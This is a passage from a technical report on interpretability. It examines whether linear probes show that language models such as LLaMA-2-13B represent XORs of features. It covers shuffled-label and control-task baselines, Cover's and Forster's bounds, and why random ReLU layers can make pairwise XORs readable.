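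A score close to the floor needs a confidence interval. With 600 test sentences, the standard error at 75 per cent accuracy is about 1.8 points, so a 95 per cent interval extends about 3.5 points either way. On the excess scale, which divides by 1 − floor (0.25 here), that becomes about 0.14 either way. A probe at 77 per cent is therefore indistinguishable from one at the floor, while one at 80 per cent is probably above it. With 2,000 test sentences, the standard error falls to about one point. Separating 76 per cent from 75 by two standard errors takes about 7,500 sentences. These figures assume the sentences are independent, so if a test set contains twins, the interval should come from resampling whole pairs.

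## What the probe can fit by itself: capacity, shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe can do well on its training sentences by fitting each one separately, without detecting any general feature. Marks's probes on LLaMA-2-13B had 5,121 parameters (a weight for each of the 5,120 activations, plus a constant) and only about 2,400 training sentences. Several controls measure how much of a probe's score could come from this spare capacity.

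### Fitting any labels at all

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. For N points in d dimensions, the number is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula requires the points to be in general position, which means no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. For four points in a plane it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are XOR and its opposite.

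When N is at most d + 1, the sum equals 2^N, so a flat boundary can reproduce every labelling. Marks used 2,400 sentences, far below the limit of 5,121. If their activations are in general position, a linear probe can reach 100 per cent training accuracy on the XOR, on the truth of the statements, or on labels assigned by coin flip. Its training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the activations contain an XOR.

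Randomly scattered points are almost certain to be in general position, but the activations of similar sentences cluster in a small part of the space. The different city names presumably still keep them in general position. If so, a probe can exploit tiny differences between sentences, but only with large weights.

### Fewer dimensions, more data, smaller weights

Projecting the activations onto fewer dimensions before training the probe reduces this capacity. The table, calculated for this report, shows the effect for 2,400 sentences. The middle column applies Cover's formula. The last column gives the approximate training accuracy of a least-squares probe on coin-flip labels. This accuracy is Φ(√(h/(1−h))), where h is the number of adjustable weights divided by the number of sentences and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

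| Dimensions kept | Labellings a probe can fit perfectly | Training accuracy on coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | almost none | 56% |
| 500 | almost none | 70% |
| 1,199 | half | 84% |
| 2,399 or more | all | 100% |

The middle column changes abruptly. With 1,100 dimensions instead of 1,199, a probe can perfectly fit fewer than one in 30,000 labellings. But a probe that can't fit random labels perfectly can still fit them well, so a training accuracy of 70 per cent would mean nothing even with 500 dimensions.

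In Marks's PCA plots, the XOR first appeared around the sixth component, so keeping the top 50 would probably preserve it while removing most of the probe's capacity to memorise. The researcher should compute the components from the training activations alone. If the XOR probe then fails, the result is ambiguous, because a low-salience XOR may lie in the discarded components.

Adding much more data has a similar effect. In 5,120 dimensions, a probe can perfectly fit half of all possible labellings of 10,242 sentences. Marks's later set of 10,000 inputs would give 8,000 training examples under the same 80/20 split, and a probe could still fit nearly every labelling of those. The attempted replication on Amazon reviews used 100,000 training texts. If the model in that replication had a similar number of dimensions, a probe could have fitted almost no labelling perfectly, so even its training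 accuracy would have been informative.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, changes which solution training finds but not which labellings a flat boundary can reproduce. An idealised calculation made for this report assumes that each activation has a part of length s that no other sentence shares, and that the XOR shifts activations by a distance X along one common direction. Memorising N labels with a fixed margin takes squared weights totalling N/s², while using the XOR direction takes 4/X². The XOR direction needs smaller weights whenever X is greater than 2s/√N, which for 2,400 sentences is about 4 per cent of s. A penalised probe can therefore learn a faint XOR instead of memorising the labels, and more data lowers the threshold. A very strong penalty, however, also reduces the probe's use of any low-salience direction, including the XOR's.

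### The shuffled-label control

Held-out accuracy is much harder to inflate. If the test sentences are independent of the training sentences, a probe trained on coin flips will average 50 per cent on them however many weights it has. The shuffled-label control checks whether this holds for the experiment as the researcher actually ran it:

1. Train the probe on the real labels and record its held-out accuracy.
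2. Randomly permute the labels over the whole dataset, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Repeat every step of the original procedure on the permuted labels, including the split, any choice of layer or penalty, and the training.
4. Record the new held-out accuracy, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Compute p = (1 + k) / (1 + m), where m is the number of shuffles and k is the number that scored at least as high as the real labels.

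The p-value is the chance of a score at least this high if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p is 0.001, and p is 0.004 if three shuffles match or exceed the real score.

With 600 test sentences, accuracy scores on shuffled labels have a standard deviation of about two points. Their average may be slightly below 50 per cent. A probe that always predicted the more common training label would average 48.5 per cent (calculated here), because in a balanced dataset that label is the less common one in the test set.

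The shuffled-label control detects procedures that overfit to the test set. A researcher who probes all 40 layers of LLaMA-2-13B and reports the best test score could get about 54 per cent on average with shuffled labels, if the layers' scores were independent. Repeating the choice of layer in every shuffle reveals this inflation. The control also detects the use of test labels to select which activations to keep.

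For XORs, though, a low p-value is easy to misread. An OR-type probe scores 75 per cent with no XOR information. That is about 12 standard deviations above the shuffled average, so its p-value would be as low as the number of shuffles allows. The test rejects the claim that the labels are unrelated to the activations, but that claim is false even for a model that represents only a and b.

The control also doesn't help explain where an interaction term came from. It uses the same activations throughout, so if random weights had mixed a and b, the XOR probe would still do better on the real labels than on shuffled ones. Only a comparison with another network can test whether random weights produced the term.

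### What to shuffle

Shuffling labels sentence by sentence also hides twin leakage, which can move a memorising probe's score to 90 or 10 per cent. The shuffle breaks the fixed relation between the labels of a statement and its negation, so the memorising probe scores about 50 per cent on the control, even though leakage distorted its original score.

Shuffling by twin pair avoids this. For each pair, the researcher flips a coin and either keeps both labels or reverses both. This breaks the link between labels and features while preserving the relation between the twins' labels. If the split had ignored the pairs, a memorising probe would score 90 per cent on the shuffled data for has_not ⊕ label, which is the same for both twins, and 10 per cent for has_alice ⊕ has_not, which is opposite for the two. A score far from 50 per cent in either direction would therefore indicate a leak.

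A control could also keep the effects of a and b and shuffle everything else. Researchers do this with other nuisance variables. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Earlier positions in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main text beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

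The same method fails for XORs. Every sentence with the same values of a and b has the same XOR label, so shuffling labels within a combination changes nothing. Shuffling the labels of the four combinations is not much better, because there are only three ways to divide them into two equal groups: by a, by b, and by their XOR.

A workable alternative is to shuffle parts of the activations. This proposal adapts a standard method from the analysis of variance. The researcher estimates the separate effects of a and b, subtracts them, shuffles the remainders among the sentences, and adds the effects back. The new activations still contain a and b at full strength, but with no systematic interaction between them. Probes trained on these activations show the score this training procedure reaches without XOR information, which may be 75 per cent or, as often happens with logistic regression, lower.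 The method assumes that the remainders vary in the same way for all four combinations of a and b, and twin sentences should be kept together in the shuffle.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffled labels have no pattern for a probe to find, whereas real labels often follow particular words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control that keeps this regularity. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. They drew one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn such a task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

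Barez and colleagues describe a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, a description that also fits a plain shuffle. But in a control task each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears, so a probe that memorises the labels does better on the test set when the same words recur there. The pair shuffle for has_not ⊕ label is in effect a control task, because one coin flip sets the label for both a statement and its negation.

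Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and compared it with an untrained recurrent network run on ELMo's trained word vectors. Two of the control accuracies below were calculated by subtracting the reported selectivity from the linguistic-task accuracy.

| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
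| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the control, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, though. The last two rows are more relevant to untrained baselines. The trained second layer beat the untrained network by only 0.3 points on the real task, but its selectivity was almost 11 points higher. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the untrained network relied more on word identity, so two networks with the same probe accuracy can provide different kinds of information.

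Some of Hewitt and Liang's remedies carry over to XORs better than others. Limiting the size of the hidden layer or the rank of the weight matrix worked well for part-of-speech tagging, but it does nothing for a linear XOR probe, whose weights form a single vector and so have rank one. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, didn't reliably help. Training on fewer sentences improved selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, and Hewitt and Liang cite an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which smaller training sets made trained networks clearly outperform untrained ones. An XOR with its own direction should be learnable from relatively few sentences, so accuracy after 100 or 200 training sentences would be worth reporting.

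*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, which makes it a poor stand-in for a probe that learns a linguistic rule.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity gave the wrong result. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48 per cent on the part-of-speech control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This gap made it the least selective method, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that representations cannot encode random labels, so that success on them must come from the probe. This assumption is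 especially doubtful for XORs, because a network that mixes its features thoroughly may make many arbitrary functions of them linearly readable. A probe could then learn these functions without memorising anything.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that must memorise each label saves few bits. According to the paper, this measure doesn't need the careful tuning of probe size that selectivity does.

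Counting bits also helps to detect XORs. Without an interaction term, a linear probe's lowest possible loss on balanced data is one bit per label, which it reaches by predicting 50 per cent for every input. The OR-type probe therefore cannot have a loss below one bit, despite its 75 per cent accuracy. A held-out loss reliably below one bit would be evidence of an interaction term, even if the accuracy was below 75 per cent.

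### Thirty-five ways to split eight combinations

Control tasks become more useful for XORs when there is a third feature c. Three binary features have eight combinations, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each division is a labelling that depends only on a, b and c, and a researcher can train a probe on each one using the same activations. Marks's sentences have three suitable features, has_alice, has_not and label.

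Seven of the 35 are the basic features and their XORs. The other 28 are of three kinds, each including versions with some features negated. The classification and the floors are derived here.

| Kind of split | Number | Example of a "yes" group | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic feature | 3 | a | 100% |
| Majority | 4 | at least two of a, b and c | 100% |
| Selector | 12 | b if a is true, otherwise c | 87.5% |
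| Exception | 12 | a, but reversed if b and c are both true | 87.5% |
| Pairwise XOR | 3 | a ⊕ b | 75% |
| Three-way XOR | 1 | a ⊕ b ⊕ c | 75% |

Each floor is the best accuracy a linear probe can reach when the three effects simply add. The floors differ so much that comparing raw accuracies would be misleading. An accuracy of 90 per cent is an excess of 0.6 on an XOR but 0.2 on a selector, and it is below the floor for a majority. The useful comparison is between the excess on the XORs and the excess on the 24 selectors and exceptions.

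The number of separable splits also reveals how many interactions the activations contain. If a, b and c have only their separate effects, a linear probe can separate 7 of the 35. Suppose that each interaction term points in its own direction. Adding one for a and b makes 16 splits separable, adding another for a and c makes 25, and adding the last pair makes 34. Only the three-way XOR needs a term that depends on all three features at once. (These counts are also derived here.)

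A model that had learned a ⊕ b, and nothing else of the kind, should therefore separate about 16 splits. Activations that mix all the features should separate 34 or 35, which would leave little reason to think that XOR is special. Marks found near-perfect probes for the XORs he tried, so his data may well be close to the second case. If all three pairwise XORs have strong linear readouts, all 28 other splits should be readable too, including ones with exceptions, such as "the speaker is Alice, unless the sentence is both negated and true, in which case it is Bob". No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the 35 splits, or any control task for Boolean combinations, on a language model.

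The comparison doesn't show whether the mixing was learned, because a network with random weights might also separate all 35 splits. Three features also give few control splits for a permutation test. A fourth would raise the number of balanced splits to 6,435, only 15 of which are basic features or XORs.

### The same question in neuroscience

Neuroscientists who study populations of neurons train linear classifiers on all balanced splits and call their average accuracy the shattering dimensionality. The idea is closely associated with Silvia Bernardi, Marcus Benna and colleagues, who presented work on the geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) and published it in full in 2020. They argued that neural activity can represent a few variables in a form that generalises while still allowing a linear classifier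 to decode many other splits.

An average over splits also needs a baseline. If three features are perfectly decodable and their effects add, the best linear boundaries average 88.6 per cent accuracy over the 35 splits in the table. Trained classifiers may score lower, but a shattering dimensionality of 85 per cent wouldn't by itself imply any interaction.

A companion measure, cross-condition generalisation, tests a classifier on conditions missing from its training data. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates it with red and blue triangles and circles. The researcher trains a classifier to tell triangles from circles using only red shapes, then tests it on blue ones. Marks's transfer test from "Alice:" to "Bob:" sentences has the same design. The shape classifier generalises well if the representations of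 the four stimuli form a square, with shape and colour in perpendicular directions. A strong interaction between shape and colour makes their XOR easy to read, but it also makes shape harder to transfer between colours.

An XOR can pass such a test if there is a third feature to vary. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* studied a task in which an XOR determined reward. Early in learning, neural activity was high-dimensional and encoded all the available variables. As the animals learned which combination predicted the outcome, the activity became lower-dimensional, and XOR classifiers became much more accurate on conditions they had not been trained on (p < 0.001, one-sided). The paper notes that movement preparation or reward expectation could also explain this improvement, and reports a second experiment designed to exclude those explanations.

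That XOR had an obvious use, unlike has_alice ⊕ has_not, but the method would be easy to apply to Marks's data by training the XOR probe on true statements and testing it on false ones. The probe should transfer if the interaction between "Alice" and "not" has the same direction in both. If it transfers badly, the XOR direction depends on the rest of the sentence and would be hard to call a single feature of the model.

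### How many XORs can fit

The number of dimensions also limits how many XORs can be linearly readable at once. The commenter who applied Forster's theorem to RAX used a table with one row for each of the 2^n combinations of n binary features and one column for each group of features. Each entry is +1 or −1, depending on the XOR of that group's features in that row. If linear probes read every XOR without error, the sign of the dot product between a row's activation vector and a column's weight vector gives the entry. The table's sign-rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which such vectors exist.

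Forster proved that the sign-rank of an N × N table is at least N divided by its spectral norm, as *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) recounts. The spectral norm is the most by which the table, used as a matrix, can stretch a vector. The columns of the XOR table are all perpendicular and have length √N, so its spectral norm is √N and its sign-rank is at least √N, or 2^(n/2). For 25 features this is about 5,793, which exceeds the width of LLaMA-2-13B's activations, so the model can make every XOR exactly separable for at most 24 features.

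The word "exactly" matters because far fewer dimensions can be enough when some errors are allowed. In *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026) let each probe misclassify a small share ε of the inputs, however one weights them. They proved that n^(O(√n log(1/ε))) dimensions are then enough for the XOR table of n features, which is far below 2^(n/2) for large n. Their lower bound grows only in proportion to n. For 25 features and 1 per cent error, the inequality behind it requires only nine dimensions (calculated here).

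Forster's theorem refutes the strongest form of RAX only if "linearly represents" means separation without errors, but researchers judge real probes by near-perfect accuracy. This doesn't make the approximate version plausible for LLaMA. Bindua and colleagues' construction gives each product of a limited number of features its own dimension. With 25 features and products of up to five, it would need 68,406 dimensions, so their result leaves open whether 5,120 could be enough.

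Neither bound rules out representing the XORs of all pairs. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, so giving every feature and every pairwise AND (the product ab) its own direction takes 5,050 dimensions, which fits in a model with 5,120. The model could fit many more if few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for linear readouts of m features when at most k are active. Pairwise XORs are true too often to benefit directly, because an active feature's XOR with every inactive feature is true. ANDs are true much less often, since k active basic features make only k(k − 1)/2 of them true. A network could therefore store the ANDs compactly, and a probe could still read any pairwise XOR as a + b − 2ab.

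## Why a random layer can make XOR readable

A layer can make the XOR of two features linearly readable without any training. The XOR requires an interaction term, and a ReLU neuron with random weights on the two features produces one about half the time. Whether a probe can pick that term out depends on how many other features drive the same neurons and how many neurons it can average over.

### One neuron with random weights

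Suppose a ReLU neuron with no bias receives a with weight u and b with weight v. Its output is ReLU(ua + vb), which is 0 at (0,0), ReLU(u) at (1,0), ReLU(v) at (0,1) and ReLU(u + v) at (1,1). The table gives these outputs for weights of size 1 and 0.6 with each combination of signs. The interaction is the output at (1,1), minus the outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), plus the output at (0,0).

| u | v | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Interaction |
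|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

When the weights share a sign, the interaction is zero, because the neuron either passes its whole input on or stays off. When the signs differ, the interaction is −min(|u|, |v|). In the third row, b has no effect by itself, since the neuron is already off, but it lowers the output by 0.6 when a is present. In the fourth row, b raises the output by 0.6 by itself and has no effect when a is present.

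If a probe can also read a and b, for instance because a skip connection carries them past the layer, one neuron with opposite signs is enough. With u = 1 and v = −1 the neuron outputs 1 only when a is true and b is false, and

a ⊕ b = b − a + 2 ReLU(a − b).

For independent standard normal weights, the mean interaction is −(2 − √2)/√(2π), or about −0.23. In a wide layer, the vector r of all the neurons' interactions is about 60 per cent as long as p, the vector for a's separate effect. Part of r lies in the plane of p and q, but its component perpendicular to that plane is half as long as p. (These figures were calculated for this report.) With only two features and no noise, a linear probe on a wide random layer could therefore classify a ⊕ b perfectly.

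### Every pair at once

A language model represents far more than two features, and all of them may drive the same neurons. Hänni and colleagues proved that a random layer can still make every pairwise AND readable if few features are active at a time. Their Theorem 3 covers m binary features, of which at most s are true in any input, and a single ReLU layer with independent normal weights and no bias. About 1/ε² neurons, up to factors that depend on the logarithm of m, are enough to give all m(m − 1)/2 ANDs an ε-linear representation, except with negligible probability. With s held constant, as the theorem assumes, adding more features requires few extra neurons.

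This standard, a readout within ε of the feature's true value, is stricter than separability. A commenter on Marks's post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), gave an example of the difference. Let x and y be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, let a be true when x is above one half, and let b be true when y is above one half. A straight line can separate the true cases of a from the false ones, and another can do the same for b. No straight line can do this for a AND b, because its true cases fill one quarter of the square, and the corner of that quarter extends into the false cases.

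Hänni and colleagues use nearly the same square to argue that a further MLP layer may not help either, but that argument seems mistaken. If we shift the coordinates so that the thresholds are at zero, x − ReLU(x − y) is the smaller of x and y, which is positive exactly when both features are true. A layer with three ReLU neurons can compute it. (We worked out this counterexample for this report.) However, the square has no margin between true and false cases, so a little noise in the activations is enough to spoil the readout. ε-linear representations avoid this problem. If two readouts are within ε of a and b respectively, then ReLU(their sum − 1) is within 2ε of a AND b.

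The proof of Theorem 3 constructs a readout for each pair of features. For features a and b, whose weights into a given neuron are u and v, the readout gives that neuron's output a positive coefficient if u and v have the same sign and a negative coefficient if they don't. Let z be the total input from the other active features, so the neuron's output is ReLU(ua + vb + z). There are three cases.

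- If a and b are both false, the output depends only on z. The signs of u and v have nothing to do with z, so the positive and negative counts cancel on average.
- If only a is true, the output depends on u and z, but the sign of v is still a coin flip, and the counts cancel again. The same holds if only b is true.
- If both are true, the output depends on u + v + z. Weights with the same sign add up to a large positive or large negative number, and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. ReLU keeps the large positive sums and cuts off the large negative ones, so neurons whose weights agree have a higher output on average.

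The readout is therefore about zero unless both features are true, and a scaling factor sets it to 1 when they are. Hänni and colleagues took the idea from neurons that square their input. The square of ua + vb + z contains the term 2uv·ab, and weighting each neuron by uv isolates that term when the neurons are averaged. For ReLU, the weighting only has to change sign whenever u or v does.

The layer also makes the basic features readable. Multiplying each neuron's output by the sign of u gives an average of 0.40 when a is true and 0 when it is false, whatever the values of the other features (calculated for this report). Since a ⊕ b = a + b − 2ab, the layer makes the XOR readable too. The random weights were chosen without reference to a or b, and the same weights work for every other pair of features.

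The theorem guarantees that a good readout exists, but not that logistic regression will find it. Hänni and colleagues make the same distinction in a remark on their proof.

### Roger's random networks

Fabien Roger, who had found Marks's scores below 50 per cent suspicious, tested random networks and reported the result in the comments on Marks's post. He generated artificial inputs of d numbers, each −1 or 1, and passed them through ten randomly initialised ReLU MLPs with skip connections. Each number counted as a basic feature.

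The random layers made XORs of features readable when Roger built the input from many copies of a shorter vector, so that each feature appeared many times, but not when the features were independent of each other. He thought features in transformers are often very redundant in this way, but perhaps not enough for XORs to appear by accident. Marks replied that language models might contain more redundancy than he had expected.

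This was a quick experiment, reported in a few sentences. Roger posted a link to his code, but the comment gives no dimensions, accuracies or numbers of copies, so it doesn't establish how much redundancy a random network needs.

The negative half of Roger's result probably doesn't contradict Theorem 3, although both concern ReLU layers with random weights, because the theorem requires sparse inputs and Roger's were as dense as possible. In the theorem, a false feature contributes 0 to a neuron's input, and at most s features contribute. In Roger's data, a false feature contributes −1 times its weight, so all d features contribute to every neuron on every input. This explanation is inferred from the mathematics, and neither Roger nor Hänni and colleagues tested it.

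### How background activity hides the interaction

A ReLU is linear except at the point where it switches on, so a neuron can only mix a and b if they push its input across that point. Take u = v = 1. The interaction is then zero unless the background z lies between −2 and 0. Within that range it rises to 1 at z = −1 and falls back to zero. (With a background, even weights that share a sign can interact.)

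If z varies normally around zero with a standard deviation σ that is large compared with u and v, the average interaction is approximately

uv / (σ√(2π)).

With σ = 10 and both weights equal to 1, the interaction is 0.04. The neuron is on about half the time, so a by itself raises the average output by about 0.5, and the interaction is only 8 per cent of that. In about twelve cases out of thirteen, the background keeps the neuron on or off whatever the values of a and b, so they don't interact.

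About 100 other active features produce a standard deviation of 10 if their weights are standard normal. In general, the interaction shrinks in proportion to 1/√s as the number of active features s grows, and Hänni and colleagues derive the same rate in their appendix. The effect of a single feature doesn't shrink. The neuron's output also varies more, in proportion to √s. The sign-agreement readout has to average over enough neurons to overcome both changes, so the number it needs grows as s². The table, calculated here for standard normal weights, shows how quickly the required number of neurons grows. "Typical error" means the standard deviation of the readout after scaling it to average 1 when both features are true.

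| Active features, including a and b | Average response per neuron to a AND b | Neurons for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.234 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 72,000 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 7.7 million |

The detailed version of the theorem in the appendix gives an error proportional to √s rather than s. But the last step of its proof scales the readout up to 1 without scaling up the error by the same factor. Correcting this gives the s² growth in the table. The correction doesn't affect Theorem 3 itself, where s is constant.

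Unlike the sign-agreement readout, a trained probe can learn to cancel the contributions of the other features, so it may need far fewer neurons than the table shows. A separate body of theory covers how much this can reduce the number of neurons needed.

### How many neurons dense inputs need

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, analysed this kind of probe, with a frozen layer of N random neurons and a linear readout trained on unlimited data. They draw input vectors uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, so all the coordinates vary at once, and they measure squared error. If N grows more slowly than d² (formally, no faster than d^(2−δ) for some positive δ), the best readout does no better than a constant on any function that has no linear part. If N grows faster than d², the readout can fit every quadratic function almost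 perfectly, provided the activation function has a quadratic component, as ReLU does. Products of three coordinates need on the order of d³ neurons, and the exponent keeps rising with the number of coordinates multiplied.

The pattern also appeared in a simulation with d between 20 and 100, where the target was the sum of the squares of half the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the other half. Averaged over ten repetitions, the random layer did no better than a constant. This target resembles an XOR because rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns x² − y² into 2xy, which makes the target a sum of pairwise products. Both forms are equally hard for a layer whose weights have no preferred direction. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that some network with a number of neurons proportional to d can approximate the same function well. The difficulty comes from using random weights that aren't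 suited to the target.

Roger's inputs lie on the corners of a cube, not on a sphere. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) gives a more general theorem that covers both cases. An elementary argument for the cube, derived here, applies to any layer, random or trained.

Let each feature be −1 or 1. The product xy of two features x and y is then −1 when they differ and 1 when they agree, so it carries the same information as their XOR. If the features are independent and balanced, all the features and their pairwise products are uncorrelated with one another. The fractions of variance that linear probes on n activations can explain, summed over all these targets, are therefore at most n. If k features are perfectly readable, they account for k of that total, so the fractions for their k(k − 1)/2 XORs sum to at most n − k.

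A plain skip connection keeps the number of activations equal to the number of inputs, so n = d in Roger's networks. If all d independent features were perfectly readable, they would use the whole budget and leave none for XORs. Even if the random layers destroyed every basic feature, an average of at most 2/(d − 1) of each XOR's variance could be explained, or 0.2 per cent for d = 1,000. The table shows how copying the features changes this for 1,000 activations.

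| Copies of each feature | Distinct features | Pairwise XORs | Highest possible average share of XOR variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 0% |
| 5 | 200 | 19,900 | 4% |
| 10 | 100 | 4,950 | 18% |
| 25 | 40 | 780 | 100% |

The last column assumes that the basic features remain perfectly readable. It limits the explained variance averaged over all pairs, not the accuracy. An OR-type probe, for example, explains none of the XOR's variance but still gets three of the four corners right. A trained network could use all its capacity to make a few useful XORs perfectly readable. Random weights don't favor particular pairs, so the expected explained variance for any pair can't be much above the average. This difference suggests that a random baseline should be weakest when a model has many dense features and few redundant ones.

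The table gives only an upper limit, but redundancy also helps in practice. If a feature appears 25 times in the input, its total weight on a random neuron is the sum of 25 independent normal weights, which is also normal but with a larger variance. The first random layer therefore behaves exactly like a layer with 40 inputs, larger weights and 1,000 neurons. Copying the features makes the layer wider relative to the number of features it mixes. For k distinct features, the interaction between a typical pair is about 0.8/√k times the effect of a single feature (also calculated here), which is 13 per cent for 40 features and 2.5 per cent for 1,000.

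Ghorbani and colleagues suggest something similar at the end of their analysis. They write that if the data lie close to a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions, one might hope that the number of random neurons needed depends on the subspace's dimension. Data with copied features are an extreme case.

### Why sparse features escape the limit

Sparse features seem to break the d² rule, because the number of neurons needed in Theorem 3 hardly depends on m. Part of the difference comes from how each result measures success. Suppose that a AND b is true once in 1,000 inputs. Its variance, about 0.001, is the mean squared error of the best constant prediction. A readout with an error of 0.1 on every input has a mean squared error of 0.01, ten times as large, so it is worse than a constant by the standard of Ghorbani and colleagues. But it still clearly distinguishes the inputs where both features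 are true, where it gives at least 0.9, from the rest, where it gives at most 0.1.

The second standard is usually the relevant one for a probing experiment. A researcher who wants to test has_alice ⊕ has_not builds a dataset in which each feature is true half the time. If the other features remain sparse in that dataset, the random layer's readout for the AND is still within ε of the truth, and the XOR probe can work very well. A random layer could therefore make the XOR of almost any pair of features readable once a researcher balances them, even though its readouts would explain hardly any variance on ordinary text.

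Whether language models resemble the theorem's inputs is an open question. Hänni and colleagues say they don't know whether even a large fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. Real networks might also combine a modest number of dense features, which would bring them closer to Roger's setting.

The evidence on redundancy is also indirect. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* examined the last hidden layer of several trained convolutional image classifiers. It found that in sufficiently wide layers, the neurons tend to split into groups that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise, and that the number of groups grows with the width of the layer. Redundancy in the last hidden layer of a trained image model is weak evidence about how many copies of "Alice" or "not" a random layer in a language model receives.

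### Pairs but not triples

The same analysis gives one reason to expect accidental XORs to stop at pairs. Any ReLU output can be split into two parts:

ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2.

Suppose that the inputs are −1 or 1 and the neuron has no bias. The first part is linear in the features. The second part stays the same if every feature changes sign. The product of three features, which encodes their three-way XOR, reverses when every feature changes sign, so it is uncorrelated with |t| when the features are independent and balanced. It is also uncorrelated with every single feature. A linear probe on the layer therefore cannot separate the three-way XOR, no matter how wide the layer is. (The argument is made here, but Ghorbani and colleagues note the property of ReLU behind it and shift the function slightly in their simulation to avoid it.)

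Adding biases or further layers, or coding features as 0 and 1, removes this obstacle. Even then, triples need on the order of d³ neurons, compared with d² for pairs. Shah was therefore right to expect the pattern to fade beyond pairs, at least for random layers with dense inputs.

### Only features that vary count

Many of the features active in the model never change across a probing dataset. For example, all of Marks's sentences are short English statements about where a city is, so any directions that represent "English" or "geography" are active in every sentence and always add the same amount to a given neuron's input. For the probe, this constant amount acts as a bias.

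The background has a considerably different effect if it varies across neurons instead of across sentences, so that each neuron has its own fixed value of z. If these values again have a standard deviation of 10 and u = v = 1, about one neuron in thirteen has a value between −2 and 0, and these neurons mix a and b in the same way in every sentence. The average interaction is still 8 per cent of a single feature's effect, but because it is concentrated in a few neurons, the vector r is about 23 per cent as long as p (calculated here). More importantly, a constant background adds no variation for the probe to average away.

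Whether a random layer makes XOR readable therefore depends on how many features vary independently across the dataset and how often they are active. In Marks's sentences, the speaker, the negation, the truth of the statement, the city and the country vary, and any one city appears in only a few sentences. These conditions favour an accidental XOR. In the Amazon reviews used in the failed replication, much more of the background changes from one text to the next. One commenter on Marks's post suspected that the original result depended on passages that were "very short and simple and uniform".

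Random mixing would produce this pattern, but so could the other differences between the two experiments. A more direct test would keep the model and the two features fixed and add unrelated text to the sentences. If the XOR comes from incidental mixing, its probe should get worse as the added text becomes more varied, and sooner than the probes for the basic features. Nobody appears to have reported such a test. Even under favourable conditions, XOR probes on the scrambled copy of LLaMA-2-13B performed much worse than those on the trained model with the same sentences.

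## Frozen random layers against trained ones in toy models

Researchers can directly compare a random layer with a trained one in small networks that compute Boolean functions. They first train a network with one ReLU layer and a linear readout to compute the AND or the XOR of every pair of inputs. They then give the ReLU layer new random weights, freeze it and train only the readout. Everything else stays the same, so the difference in error measures how much training the ReLU layer helps.

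The run with the frozen layer is easier to optimise. With squared error, fitting its readout is ordinary linear regression, so training finds the best readout or one close to it. Training both layers together has no such guarantee, so the measured gap between the two runs may understate what a well-trained layer could add.

### One hundred inputs and one hundred neurons

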